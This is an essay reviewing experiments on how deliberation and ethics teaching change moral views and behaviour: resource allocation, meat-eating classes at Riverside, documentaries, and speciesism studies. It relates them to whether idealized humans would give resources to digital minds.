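The 100-unit case is about dividing resources, and discussion of that subject has moved people away from the largest total. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, asked 322 participants to choose among allocations for other people. One was the most equal, one had the highest total, and one was best for the poorest person. With three recipients, for example, the options might be:

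| Option | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal | 40, 40, 40 | 120 |
| Best for the poorest | 50, 70, 90 | 210 |
| Highest total | 20, 80, 150 | 250 |

After their first choices, participants either thought about similar decisions alone or discussed them in pairs. Discussion made allocations less utilitarian and less equal, and better for the worst-off. Ueshima (2019) reports that some people who had favoured equality came to accept the reasoning behind maximin, and that these changes were long-lasting. They may have lasted because people learned to distinguish equal payments from helping the poorest, and could use that distinction again. Someone who wants to help the poorest might choose equal payments of 40 by habit, and then realize that the poorest person would prefer an unequal split that gives them 50.

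The participants were Japanese students dividing resources among other people, whereas humanity's choice would involve people from many cultures who have a personal stake in the result. Still, this is the kind of reflection that supporters of idealization hope for, and it led people toward the rule that leaves humans with 99.9 units in the example above.

### Reflection that drives people apart

Reflection might also lead different people to different places. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, predicts this with a simple model. A person choosing an action *a* feels the pull of the most profitable action (*P*), the action that is normal among their peers (*N*) and the action they think morally right (*M*). Their utility is

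*U* = −α(*a* − *P*)² − β(*a* − *N*)² − γ(*a* − *M*)²

where α, β and γ are the strengths of the three motives. The best action is a weighted average of *P*, *N* and *M*. If two people differ only in their moral ideals, *x* and *y*, the distance between their choices is

γ/(α + β + γ) × |*x* − *y*|

Suppose *P* and *N* are both 0, the two ideals are 60 and −60, and all three weights are 1. The two people choose 20 and −20. If moral reflection doubles γ, they choose 30 and −30. Both have become less selfish, but their choices are now 60 apart instead of 40.

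Kurschilgen tested the model on 640 people, mostly students in Bonn. Half were deciders, who each made 36 choices between two ways of paying themselves and a recipient. Option B paid the decider 10 tokens (10 cents) less than option A, and either raised or lowered the recipient's payment. In one task, for example, a decider could replace 110 tokens for themselves and 120 for the recipient with 100 and 204, which raised the total but increased inequality. In another, they could replace 90 and 180 with 80 and 96, which reduced inequality but lowered the total by 94 tokens.

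Participants in two of the four treatments said which option they found morally right in each task before they knew whether they would be deciders or recipients. Participants in one treatment with this moral question and one without it saw how earlier deciders had chosen. The analysis included the 266 deciders whose choices were consistent.

| | No moral question | Moral question first |
|---|---|---|
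| Tokens given up, without information about others | 37 | 71 |
| Tokens given up, with information about others | 32 | 60 |
| Polarization, without information about others | 33 | 44 |
| Polarization, with information about others | 28 | 37 |

Polarization here is the standard deviation of choices in tasks where the decider was poorer than the recipient, which is where equality and efficiency conflict most. The moral question significantly increased generosity and polarization, with or without information about other people. The information had no significant effect, even though it showed that earlier deciders had mostly been selfish.

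The most common view, held by 47% of the deciders who answered the moral question, was that it is right to raise the recipient's payment even when the recipient is already richer. This view is the closest to impartial welfarism. Another 18% favoured equality, 18% favoured helping whoever was poorer, and 14% thought it right to keep the money. When real money was at stake, most deciders became more selfish without changing their general outlook. Much of the increase in polarization came from a wider gap between men, who moved toward efficiency, and women, who moved toward equality.

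The sacrifices were tiny. The computer paid out only one task in nine, so giving up 71 tokens cost a decider about 8 cents on average. Deciders also saw their earlier moral opinions as they chose, and some may have wanted to appear consistent. The moral question brought out views people already had and included no arguments that might have changed them.

But if idealization mainly made people act on such views, it would increase their disagreement about digital minds. In the example with 100 humans and 100 digital minds, someone who cares only about efficiency would give the digital minds everything, while someone who cares only about equality would leave humans with 99.9 units. Yudkowsky proposes acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which might rule out both plans.

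## Teaching students the ethics of eating meat

None of the experiments so far gave people a serious moral argument and then checked what they did in ordinary life. Ethics teachers present such arguments every week, and the ethics of eating meat suits an experiment especially well because students choose meals every day and campus restaurants record what they buy. The topic also resembles the prediction about digital minds, because both involve people giving up something they enjoy for the sake of beings that aren't human.

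### The first classroom experiment

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports such an experiment at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer, who had taught the topic, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had found that ethicists' diets differ little from those of other professors, expected no detectable change in purchases.

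The experiment covered 1,332 students in four large introductory philosophy courses. Graduate teaching assistants led weekly discussion groups of up to 25 students in each course. For one week, about half the groups discussed eating meat and the rest discussed giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that modern meat production causes enormous suffering, and that enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason to cause it. They then discussed the article for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. A third of them said they had watched it to the end. The charity groups read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. They also discussed their article for 50 minutes and received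 a link to a film about hunger.

The assignment to groups wasn't fully random. In the spring courses, most groups met in pairs at the same time, and students enrolled without knowing which topic they would get. Schwitzgebel and colleagues couldn't arrange this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian.

About a week later, 1,032 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire for a little extra credit. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that "eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical", compared with 29% in the charity groups. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 0.12 in the meat groups and −0.46 in the charity groups. The groups differed less in their plans than in their opinions. In the meat groups, 42% planned to choose vegetarian food or meat from outside factory farms when they could,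 compared with 37% in the charity groups.

### What the students bought

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 students who had paid for food with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks and drinks. In the meat groups, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 51.6% before the discussion to 45.3% after it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is 2.6 to 10.2 percentage points. In the charity groups, the share hardly changed (51.6% before and 51.9% after).

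Compared with the charity groups, the meat groups reduced the share of their purchases that contained meat by 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.7, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. This calculation treats every purchase as independent, but one student's lunches tend to resemble each other. An analysis that accounted for this gave a similar result, with the odds that a purchase contained meat falling by 28% (confidence interval 3% to 46%).

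The effect did not appear to fade during the period the receipts covered. Meat made up 47% of the meat groups' larger purchases in the first two weeks after the discussion and 45% over the whole period after it. But most of these students had their discussion in November or on December 1, and the receipts ended on December 29, so Schwitzgebel and colleagues claim only that the effect lasted "at least several weeks".

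Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked at every purchase by the 38 students who bought the least meat after the discussion and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before it either. Meat purchases fell because many students each bought a little less, and some of them may have replaced the meat with snacks rather than vegetarian meals.

A separate test found no effect. Every student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had just added attractive vegan dishes. In both groups, 10% of the students who used the voucher chose a meal without meat. But two thirds of the vouchers went unused, and the margin of error was about six percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

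It is also unclear whether the students bought less meat because they had changed their minds. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases that contained meat was only −0.13. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the class may have worked in other ways. A student who already thought that eating meat was wrong might have decided to act on that view, and another might have just found meat less appealing. Neither would have reached a new moral view through reflection.

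### The argument about luxuries

The charity groups were there mainly for comparison, but their answers are just as relevant to impartial welfarism. Singer asks readers of his article to give up their own comforts to save strangers, which is close to impartial beneficence. Students who had read and discussed the article were no more likely than the meat groups to call luxury spending unethical. They were also less inclined to say they would avoid it themselves, averaging −0.33 on the seven-point scale compared with 0.04 in the meat groups.

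Schwitzgebel and colleagues think this could be a backlash from students who disliked having their spending challenged. Or the students may have gained a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The questionnaire didn't cover donations, so some students may have given more money anyway. Still, the same kind of teaching made students more critical of factory farming but no more critical of luxury. One plausible reason is that a student can easily swap a chicken sandwich for a cheese one, whereas Singer's conclusion would change how they live. The 100-unit verdict would require far more of people than Singer's conclusion does.

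### With and without the film

In the first experiment, the film or the vegetarian teaching assistants could have caused the whole effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested this with 730 students in three courses. All the students were assigned Rachels' article. About half the groups first watched the factory-farm film, then discussed it along with the article. The other groups spent the whole 50 minutes on discussion, which the teaching assistants tried to keep fairly unemotional. This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat.

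The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the groups that watched it and from 37% to 56% in the others. At the end of each meeting, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36% pledged in the film groups and 41% in the others. All the students who answered the questionnaire had been taught about the ethics of eating meat, so other influences during the term could explain some of the change in opinion. But the rise was about as large as the gap between the meat and charity groups in the first experiment.

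The results for purchases were different. Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared receipts from 113 of the students with receipts from 226 students outside the three courses.

| Share of purchases containing meat | All purchases, before | All purchases, after | $4.99 or more, before | $4.99 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, film and discussion | 29.6% | 20.9% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| Article and discussion | 29.8% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
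| Students outside the courses | 30.7% | 30.4% | 52.0% | 53.0% |

Across the two taught groups, the share of all purchases that contained meat fell by 6.7 percentage points (confidence interval 3.5 to 9.9), which confirms the main result of the first experiment. In the group taught without the film, the share fell by 4.7 points, which was only just statistically significant (0.1 to 9.4). Among larger purchases, it fell by 3.2 points without the film, which could easily be due to chance, and by 14.7 points with the film.

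Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that students can change their behaviour without seeing the film. That is probably right, but the evidence is thin because only 57 students who didn't see the film had receipts. The film may well have added to the effect. For the larger purchases, the drop was 11.5 points greater among students who saw it, with a margin of error of about 10.7 points even if we treat every purchase as independent. For all purchases, the difference was only 4 points, well within the margin of error.

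So an article and a calm discussion seem to be enough to change what students say about meat, but vivid footage may do more to change what they eat. The footage could also contribute to reflection, because it shows students facts about farms that they may have known only vaguely. Idealized humans would have full information, so they would know exactly what a factory farm is like, perhaps more vividly than any film could show.

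### A lecture on climate and health

The economist Andrew Jalil and two colleagues tested a lecture instead of a discussion, with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of the classes heard a lecture of just under an hour on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, and the other half heard about economic inequality. The researchers then tracked 49,289 of the students' lunches and dinners.

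Reports differ on how long the effect lasted. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to about 54% right after the lecture, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but stayed statistically significant through the full year. Both could be true, because an average over the whole year can show a drop even if the effect is gone by the end. But Jalil and his colleagues' follow-up of more than 100,000 meals, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), found a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal over three years.

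That is by far the longest-lasting effect in this literature, and it is hard to reconcile with a return to normal within one year. The follow-up has more data, so it is probably the better guide. But it still comes from one lecture at one college, and the original trial had so few classes that the two groups differed before the lecture. Control students were eating meat at about 65% of their meals, compared with 58% in the treatment group.

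The lecture is also weak evidence about concern for animals, because it was about the climate and students' own health. A student could eat less beef for the rest of their life for those reasons and still give cows no moral weight. But the trial shows that a single class can change an enjoyable habit for a long time, which makes it less likely that the effects of teaching meat ethics were bound to vanish within weeks.

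### Pamphlets and documentaries

Researchers who presented the case against meat outside a class mostly found no effect. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) gave 685 college students one of two pamphlets. One described conditions on factory farms and asked readers to stop eating meat. The other described the cruelty of puppy breeders and didn't mention diet. Across about 200,000 meals over two academic years, the farm pamphlet had no detectable effect on how often students chose meat. The confidence interval ran from a drop of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.3.

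Men did buy less poultry and fish, and women bought less beef, but both effects disappeared after two months. Haile and colleagues doubt that the effects would replicate, because they had tested many subgroups and nobody had predicted this pattern.

The pamphlet made much the same moral case as Rachels' article, so the format may explain why it had a smaller effect. A student can read a pamphlet in 5 to 15 minutes, and some only skimmed it or never opened it. Haile and colleagues suggest that a discussion may lead students to question their existing views more directly. Even so, the two results are closer than they look, because a drop of up to 2.6 points remained plausible in the pamphlet semester, and that is also the smallest drop in the confidence interval from the first Riverside experiment.

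The documentary trials show that stated intentions can be very misleading. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film on health, the environment and animal welfare, with graphic footage from farms and slaughterhouses. In one experiment, 300 people watched either the documentary or a motivational talk, then immediately reported how they expected their diets to change over the next week. Of those who saw the documentary, 68% intended to eat less meat and other animal products, compared with 20% of those who saw the talk.

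In another experiment, with 649 people, Mathur and colleagues waited 12 days before asking what participants had actually eaten. They presented the second questionnaire as an unrelated study and added questions about other foods so that participants wouldn't guess its purpose. On average, the documentary group reported eating a third of an ounce less per week than the control group, with a confidence interval from 6.1 ounces less to 5.5 ounces more. However, there were signs of an effect among people who had paid close attention to the film.

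For the third experiment, Mathur and colleagues recruited people who were interested in nutrition research and added pledges, planning exercises, a reminder email and questions about the film. In the documentary group, 60% pledged to cut down on or give up at least one animal product, but two weeks later the group again reported eating about as much of these products as the control group. Only a third of the participants completed that follow-up, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

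These results cast doubt on the self-reported pledges at Riverside, where a third of the students who answered the questionnaire said they had pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day and had kept the pledge. The receipts are less open to this doubt because they recorded what students bought rather than what they remembered or wished to report. What students report and what they buy can differ widely. In the pamphlet trial, students who called themselves vegetarians still bought meat at about one meal in six.

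### Small effects on average

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomized studies of 112 ways to get people to eat fewer animal products, with about 87,000 participants in total. The average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of meat consumption to about the 47th.

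Their summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, says they included only studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. Of the 112 results, 95 were not statistically significant on their own. When they added 22 studies that had narrowly failed to meet the standards, the average effect nearly tripled, to 0.2, so weaker methods probably make persuasion look more effective than it is. The average doesn't measure the effect of moral argument alone, since some studies relied on health advice, menu design or signs about how popular the veggie burger was. But most tried to persuade people with reasons.

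More recent trials don't change this picture much. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to cut down ate less meat than a control group during the month, but three months later the two groups had reduced their meat eating by the same amount. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, found much larger effects, but on a single meal. In an analysis of only 39 people, 73% of those who watched a film about farming and the environment used a free voucher on a vegetarian or vegan sandwich, compared with 29% of a control group. In a second study with 102 Cambridge students, a film about the ethics of animal farming had no statistically significant effect by itself. The organisation that made the films also paid for the research.

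### One-sided reading and eager students

The best evidence that moral teaching changes behaviour therefore comes from the two Riverside experiments. Both required students to read Rachels's argument against eating meat, but no article defending it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues reply that the teaching assistants raised objections in the discussions, and that philosophy teachers often assign only one side when they expect most students to disagree with it. They add that philosophers who write about the subject widely agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. If so, any effect of good reflection should be to make students eat less of it.

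This is a fair defence of the teaching, but it limits what we can learn about reflection from the experiments. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they expected the arguments to push students in one direction. The results show that students respond to a case most experts find strong, but not where students would end up if they chose their own reading or studied a question that divides philosophers more, such as whether we should always do whatever produces the most total well-being. We also can't tell how students would have responded to an equally skilful article on the other side.

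Students may also have said what they thought their teachers wanted to hear. To guard against this, Schwitzgebel and colleagues promised students that nobody would link their answers to their names, and Schwitzgebel, who sent out the questionnaire, taught only one of the four courses in the first experiment. They also argue that if students had been trying to please their teachers, the charity groups would have been more critical of luxury, and they weren't.

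The pledges show more social influence than the purchases do. Across the second experiment and four earlier courses with a similar design, 39% of students pledged when their teaching assistant had said they were vegetarian, compared with 22% when the assistant had said they ate meat. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow. But a wish to please the teacher is a poor explanation for the change in purchases, because students didn't know that anyone would study their receipts, and their purchases changed by similar amounts whatever their teaching assistant ate. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% with vegetarian assistants and from 28% to 23% with the others.

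Influence from other students is harder to rule out, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues use it to explain why students changed when ethics professors apparently don't. A class may convince students that their peers disapprove of meat, whereas ethicists already know how their colleagues eat. If students were mainly following each other, the classroom experiments overestimate the effect of the arguments. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias offers another explanation, that professors already made, as students, whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire in them. If he is right, comparisons between professors underestimate the effect of studying ethics.

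### What the students accepted

Even a student fully convinced by Rachels could rank humans far above animals. Suppose eating meat for a year gives someone 10 units of pleasure and causes 5,000 units of suffering on farms. If that person counts an animal's suffering at a hundredth of a human's, the suffering still comes to 50 units, five times the pleasure. So they should stop eating factory-farmed meat, even though they are far from neutral about species.

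They also don't have to add anything up. Someone might think we should never sacrifice an important human interest for an animal, but agree that the taste of a burger isn't important. That person would accept Rachels' conclusion and could still reject the 100-unit verdict.

The Riverside questionnaires had no question about how much an animal matters compared with a human, so any change in students' views on this would have gone unrecorded. Mathur and colleagues did ask about it in their first documentary experiment, and twelve days after the film they found no change in how people valued animals morally. But those people hadn't changed their diets either, so we can't infer from this result whether the students who bought less meat had also come to see animals as closer to equals.

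## Why people put humans before animals

Nearly everyone believes that humans matter more than animals. Their reasons are relevant to digital minds because animals are the best-studied beings that people value less than humans. If people rank animals lower because animals are less intelligent or feel less, they might give full weight to a digital mind that thinks and feels as much as a human does. But if they rank animals lower simply because animals aren't human, they would rank digital minds lower too, however rich those minds' experiences were.

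### Prejudice, loyalty or personhood

Singer argues that the preference for humans is a prejudice, like racism or sexism. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, traces Singer's argument to the principle that we must give equal weight to similar interests. On this principle, if a pig and a child suffer equally from starvation, their suffering counts equally.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended putting humans before animals, arguing that being human is morally relevant in itself. On one version of this idea, we have special duties to our own species, much as we do to our own families.

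Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, considers whether people favor humans because humans are persons, which requires abilities such as self-awareness, reasoning and planning for the future. If so, most people may not be speciesists, because they would give the same priority to an alien who was a person. Kagan also argues that Singer can't dismiss the preference for humans as a mere intuition, since Singer's own view that the capacity to feel is what matters also rests on an intuition. Hopster replies that a racist could appeal to intuition in the same way, and that Singer's principle has better support from values people already accept, such as fairness. But most people also accept loyalty to their families, which could support favoring humans if a species is more like a family than a race.

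If people put humans before animals out of prejudice, idealized humans would presumably give up that prejudice. If the reason is that they care about personhood, idealized humans would give the same priority to digital minds that were persons. If the reason is loyalty to their species, idealized humans could know everything about digital minds and still put humans first.

### Matching mental capacities

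*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested several explanations of the preference in six studies with 2,217 Americans. In the first, 250 people imagined a human and a chimpanzee with a deadly disease, and medicine for only one of them. The humans had cognitive disabilities. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same cognitive level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that humans and chimpanzees at every level could suffer equally. The second study, with 253 people, added ordinary humans, as well as enhanced humans and chimpanzees, some of whom were more intelligent than any normal person.

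| | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: human has higher capacities | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| First study: equal capacities, both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| First study: chimpanzee has higher capacities | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Second study: human has higher capacities | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Second study: equal capacities | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
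| Second study: chimpanzee has higher capacities | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Mental capacity made some difference, but most people put the human first even when the chimpanzee was more capable. On a seven-point scale, making the capacities equal reduced the average preference for the human by only about 15% in the first study and 25% in the second. This may understate the role of mental capacity, because the scale had no answer stronger than "definitely" the human. Some participants may also have doubted that the capacities were really equal. In the first study, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' capacities lower despite the instructions, but including them gave the same pattern.

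These choices show whom people put first, but not by how much. Someone who thinks a human life is worth slightly more than a chimpanzee's would save the human every time.

The capacity to suffer doesn't seem to explain the preference either. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study in which 203 people considered killing 10 individuals to save 100 of the same kind. Participants thought this was more wrong when the individuals were patients in a permanent vegetative state, who could no longer feel anything, than when they were puppies, who could feel a great deal. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 3.1 for the patients and 3.8 for the puppies. Some participants may have been thinking of the patients' families, or of what the patients would have wanted.

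Another possibility is that people judge individuals by what is normal for their species. They would then value a severely disabled human over an equally capable chimpanzee because humans can typically reason and plan. Caviola and colleagues tested this on 559 people by inventing an alien species, the Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans were as mentally advanced as humans, and others that they had only basic capacities. Averaged over several choices between individuals, the share who put the human first did not differ significantly between the two groups (55% in one and 60% in the other).

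But when the alternative was a monkey with the same capacities as the alien, 85% put the human first. In a later study, 57% were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, while 35% were willing to harm an Atlan, although participants rated the two species as about equally intelligent. Some people may have a specific bias against animals that might not extend to digital minds. Caviola and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because people may find a clever monkey harder to imagine than a clever alien.

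### Loyalty to one's own species

People may put humans first because they believe humans are superior or because they think everyone should look after their own kind. To test these explanations, Caviola and colleagues asked 214 people what a rescuer should do if a human and an equally advanced Atlan both needed help. If the rescuer was human, 56% said to help the human and 43% said to flip a coin. If the rescuer was an Atlan, 40% said to help the Atlan, 46% said to flip a coin and 14% said to help the human.

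Many people accepted aliens favouring aliens, so much of the preference looks like the loyalty that Williams defended. But they were somewhat less willing to accept this than humans favouring humans, so some of them probably also think that humans matter more in an absolute sense. The 43% who would flip a coin treated the two persons as equals, as Kagan's suggestion predicts, but a narrow majority did not.

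People can favour humans out of loyalty without believing that other minds matter less in themselves. Someone could accept that digital minds would be right to favour each other and still vote to keep the 100 units for humans.

### Harming a few to save more

Nozick described a view on which we should be utilitarians about animals but respect the rights of people. If most people held this view, they would already accept maximizing total welfare for some beings, and how they thought digital minds should be treated would depend heavily on whether they grouped those minds with animals or with people.

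Kahane and Caviola summarize ten studies, with 4,662 participants in total, that tested whether people think this way. In one, 918 people imagined that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless researchers developed a vaccine by infecting and killing 10 healthy individuals of the same species. On the same scale from 1 to 7, participants rated this 2.85 on average for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. Sixty-five percent of participants said that killing 10 humans was never right, however many it saved, and 25% said the same about pigs. Those who named a number wanted killing 10 to save an average of 201 humans or 51 pigs, whereas a strict utilitarian would require only 11 in either case.

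Another study included trades between species:

| | Morally right | Never right, however many it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people aren't utilitarians even about animals. They think people also apply their rule against harming humans to animals, but much more weakly. A study of 124 people supports this, using a statistical method that separates reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many. The reluctance was much weaker for animals than for humans (by 1.15 standard deviations), but the wish to save the many was about equally strong for both.

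However, the case against Nozick's formula is weaker than it first appears. Four in five people approved of killing 10 pigs to save 100, so the formula correctly predicts most people's answer. In another study, people rated destroying 10 objects, such as chairs, to save 100 at only 5.83 out of 7 on average. Kahane and Caviola interpret this as a very weak rule against harming objects. But some participants may have thought that chairs raise no moral question and chosen the midpoint, which meant "neither right nor wrong". Some may have chosen the midpoint for pigs for the same reason.

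The first row of the table counts most against the prediction about digital minds. For the 83.8% who would never kill 10 humans to save any number of pigs, the size of the gain makes no difference, so a being that gets 1,000 times as much from each resource has no better claim than one that gets twice as much. Taking resources from people is different from killing them, although humans left with nothing would die too. People might also refuse a trade for pigs but accept it for beings that think as they do.

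These answers were hypothetical, but real choices follow a similar pattern. Researchers told 208 Oxford students about a plan for painful medical experiments on 50 human infants, or on 50 young pigs, that would help thousands of others of the same species. The students didn't know the plan was fictional, and could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against it. They gave an average of 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs.

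### Emotion and deliberation

*Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that reflection strengthened people's preference for humans over animals. If the preference were a snap reaction, reflection should have weakened it. Participants read a text, like the ones in Capraro's experiments on impartial beneficence, that asked them to rely either on emotion or on reason. In one study, 660 people chose whom to save, on a scale from 1 (definitely the chimpanzee or pig) to 7 (definitely the human or dog). In another, 508 people said how they would divide $100 between two charities.

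| | Told to rely on emotion | Told to rely on reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a human rather than a chimpanzee | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Saving a dog rather than a pig | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Amount for humans rather than animals | $55 | $73 |
| Amount for dogs rather than pigs | $74 | $63 |

Reasoning made people more partial to humans but less partial to dogs. A third study, which also used elephants, found the same result. A further experiment included a group that received no instructions. Compared with that group, people encouraged to reason gave humans more priority, and people encouraged to rely on emotion gave them less.

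Caviola and Capraro think that people favour the beings they like when told to rely on emotion, and the beings they think have higher moral status when told to rely on reason. This explains the results for dogs well, because participants liked dogs much more than pigs but gave the two almost the same moral status. It explains the results for humans less well. In the second study, participants liked humans and animals about equally and gave humans higher status, as the explanation requires. But in the third, the gap between humans and animals was nearly as large for liking as for status.

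As in Capraro's other experiments, people could have guessed what was expected of them. But even without instructions, people who said they had deliberated favored humans more than people who said they had relied on emotion. Hopster suggests that it would count against the preference for humans if it were quick and cursory, and if people gave it up only after sustained reflection. The evidence here instead links deliberation to a stronger preference for humans, although a one-paragraph prompt is far from sustained reflection.

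The result for dogs gives more support to the view that reflection leads to neutrality about species. People seem to have noticed that they had no good reason to put dogs before pigs, and partly stopped doing so. They might do the same with humans and animals if they became convinced that they had no good reason for that ranking either, but most apparently believe they have one.

### Prejudice and education

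*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) introduced a scale that measures speciesism with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Kahane and Caviola describe a study of 257 people in which those with more speciesist views also had more racist attitudes (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist ones (0.41). They were also more likely to think that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones (0.42).

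These correlations give Singer's comparison with racism some support, but they are moderate, and many people who put humans first have no such attitudes. A shared psychological cause also wouldn't show that putting humans first is wrong. Loyalty to family, for example, isn't a mistake just because people who have it may also be loyal to their football clubs.

*Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* (Sayat and Bozo, 2025) measured speciesism in 520 people with a Turkish scale and found no difference between more and less educated people. Speciesism also had almost no correlation with age (0.05). These results are weak evidence about whether education makes people more neutral about species, because about 69% of the participants were undergraduates, the average age was 25, and only 29 people had no education beyond high school. A university degree is also a poor measure of how much someone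 has reflected on animals, since most students never take a class on the subject.

### Children and adults

Children put humans first much less often than adults do. Kahane and Caviola report a study by Matti Wilks and others in which 249 children and 224 adults chose whose lives to save. Among the adults, 61% saved one human over 100 dogs, and more than 77% saved one human over 100 pigs. Among the children, 71% saved the 100 dogs and 53% saved the 100 pigs, and 35% saved a single dog over a human.

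Most of these adults evidently gave a dog less than a hundredth of the moral weight they gave a human. In the simple version of the 100-unit case, humans keep the resources only if the weight on digital minds is below a thousandth. The study stopped at 100 animals, so it can't show how many of the adults would give a weight that low.

The children and adults had similar beliefs about how much animals can think and feel. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether they differed in how much they cared about intelligence. In the study, 152 children and 155 adults in the US and Spain heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others less smart. They then chose which of two sinking boats to save. On a scale from −1 (everyone saved the person) to 1 (everyone saved the monkey), American adults averaged −0.62 and American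 children −0.14 when the person and the monkey were equally smart. The Spanish averages were almost the same, at −0.60 and −0.18. So children care less than adults about species itself.

The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. When the person and the monkeys were all very smart, the adults leaned slightly toward the monkeys (0.16), though this could be due to chance. People may favor a human over a single animal but still let a modest number of animals outweigh that preference, at least when the animals are as smart as the human. This is weak evidence, because the researchers recruited only 91 adults, mostly by convenience, but it fits badly with the idea that most people would put one person before any number of animals.

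A child who saves a dog rather than a stranger may be acting out of affection rather than on a principle of impartiality. Many children love animals, and Caviola and Capraro found that adults who rely on emotion also give humans less priority over animals. Affection would not help a digital mind that nobody found lovable.

According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, children's total concern for all kinds of beings doesn't change with age, but older children exclude fewer beings completely. As they grow up, children seem to stop dividing beings sharply into those who matter and those who don't, and start ranking them by how much they matter.

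### Reasoned or learned

Adults could rank humans above animals because they have thought about it more, or because they have absorbed the view from the people around them. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) compared 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. Children who ate meat disapproved of eating it about as much as vegetarian children did. Older meat-eaters approved of it more, with the steepest rise at around 14, and speciesism rose most steeply at around 17. Vegetarians and vegans were low in speciesism at every age.

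This pattern suggests that many teenagers adopt a view that fits what they already eat. If better reasoning alone led people to rank humans far above animals, vegetarians should have come to do so too. But Bagus and colleagues surveyed people of different ages at roughly the same time rather than following the same people as they grew up, so another selection effect is possible. Vegetarians who came to rank humans far above animals may have gone back to eating meat, which would keep the average gap small among those who stayed vegetarian.

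The philosopher François Jaquet presents more direct evidence that people use the ranking to defend their habits. As Kahane and Caviola describe it, meat-eaters who faced ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed speciesist beliefs more strongly than those who faced arguments about health. Moral arguments may therefore strengthen the view they challenge when accepting them would mean giving something up. Hopster objects that Jaquet defines speciesism differently from Singer, and that the evidence doesn't show how much of the preference for humans comes from eating meat. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Riverside students' greater disapproval of factory farming, since people can disapprove of factory farming and still rank humans above animals.

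If people rank humans above animals mainly because they eat meat, the ranking may not extend to digital minds, since nobody eats them. But people would have an even stronger motive to rank digital minds low if the alternative were to hand over the world's resources to them.

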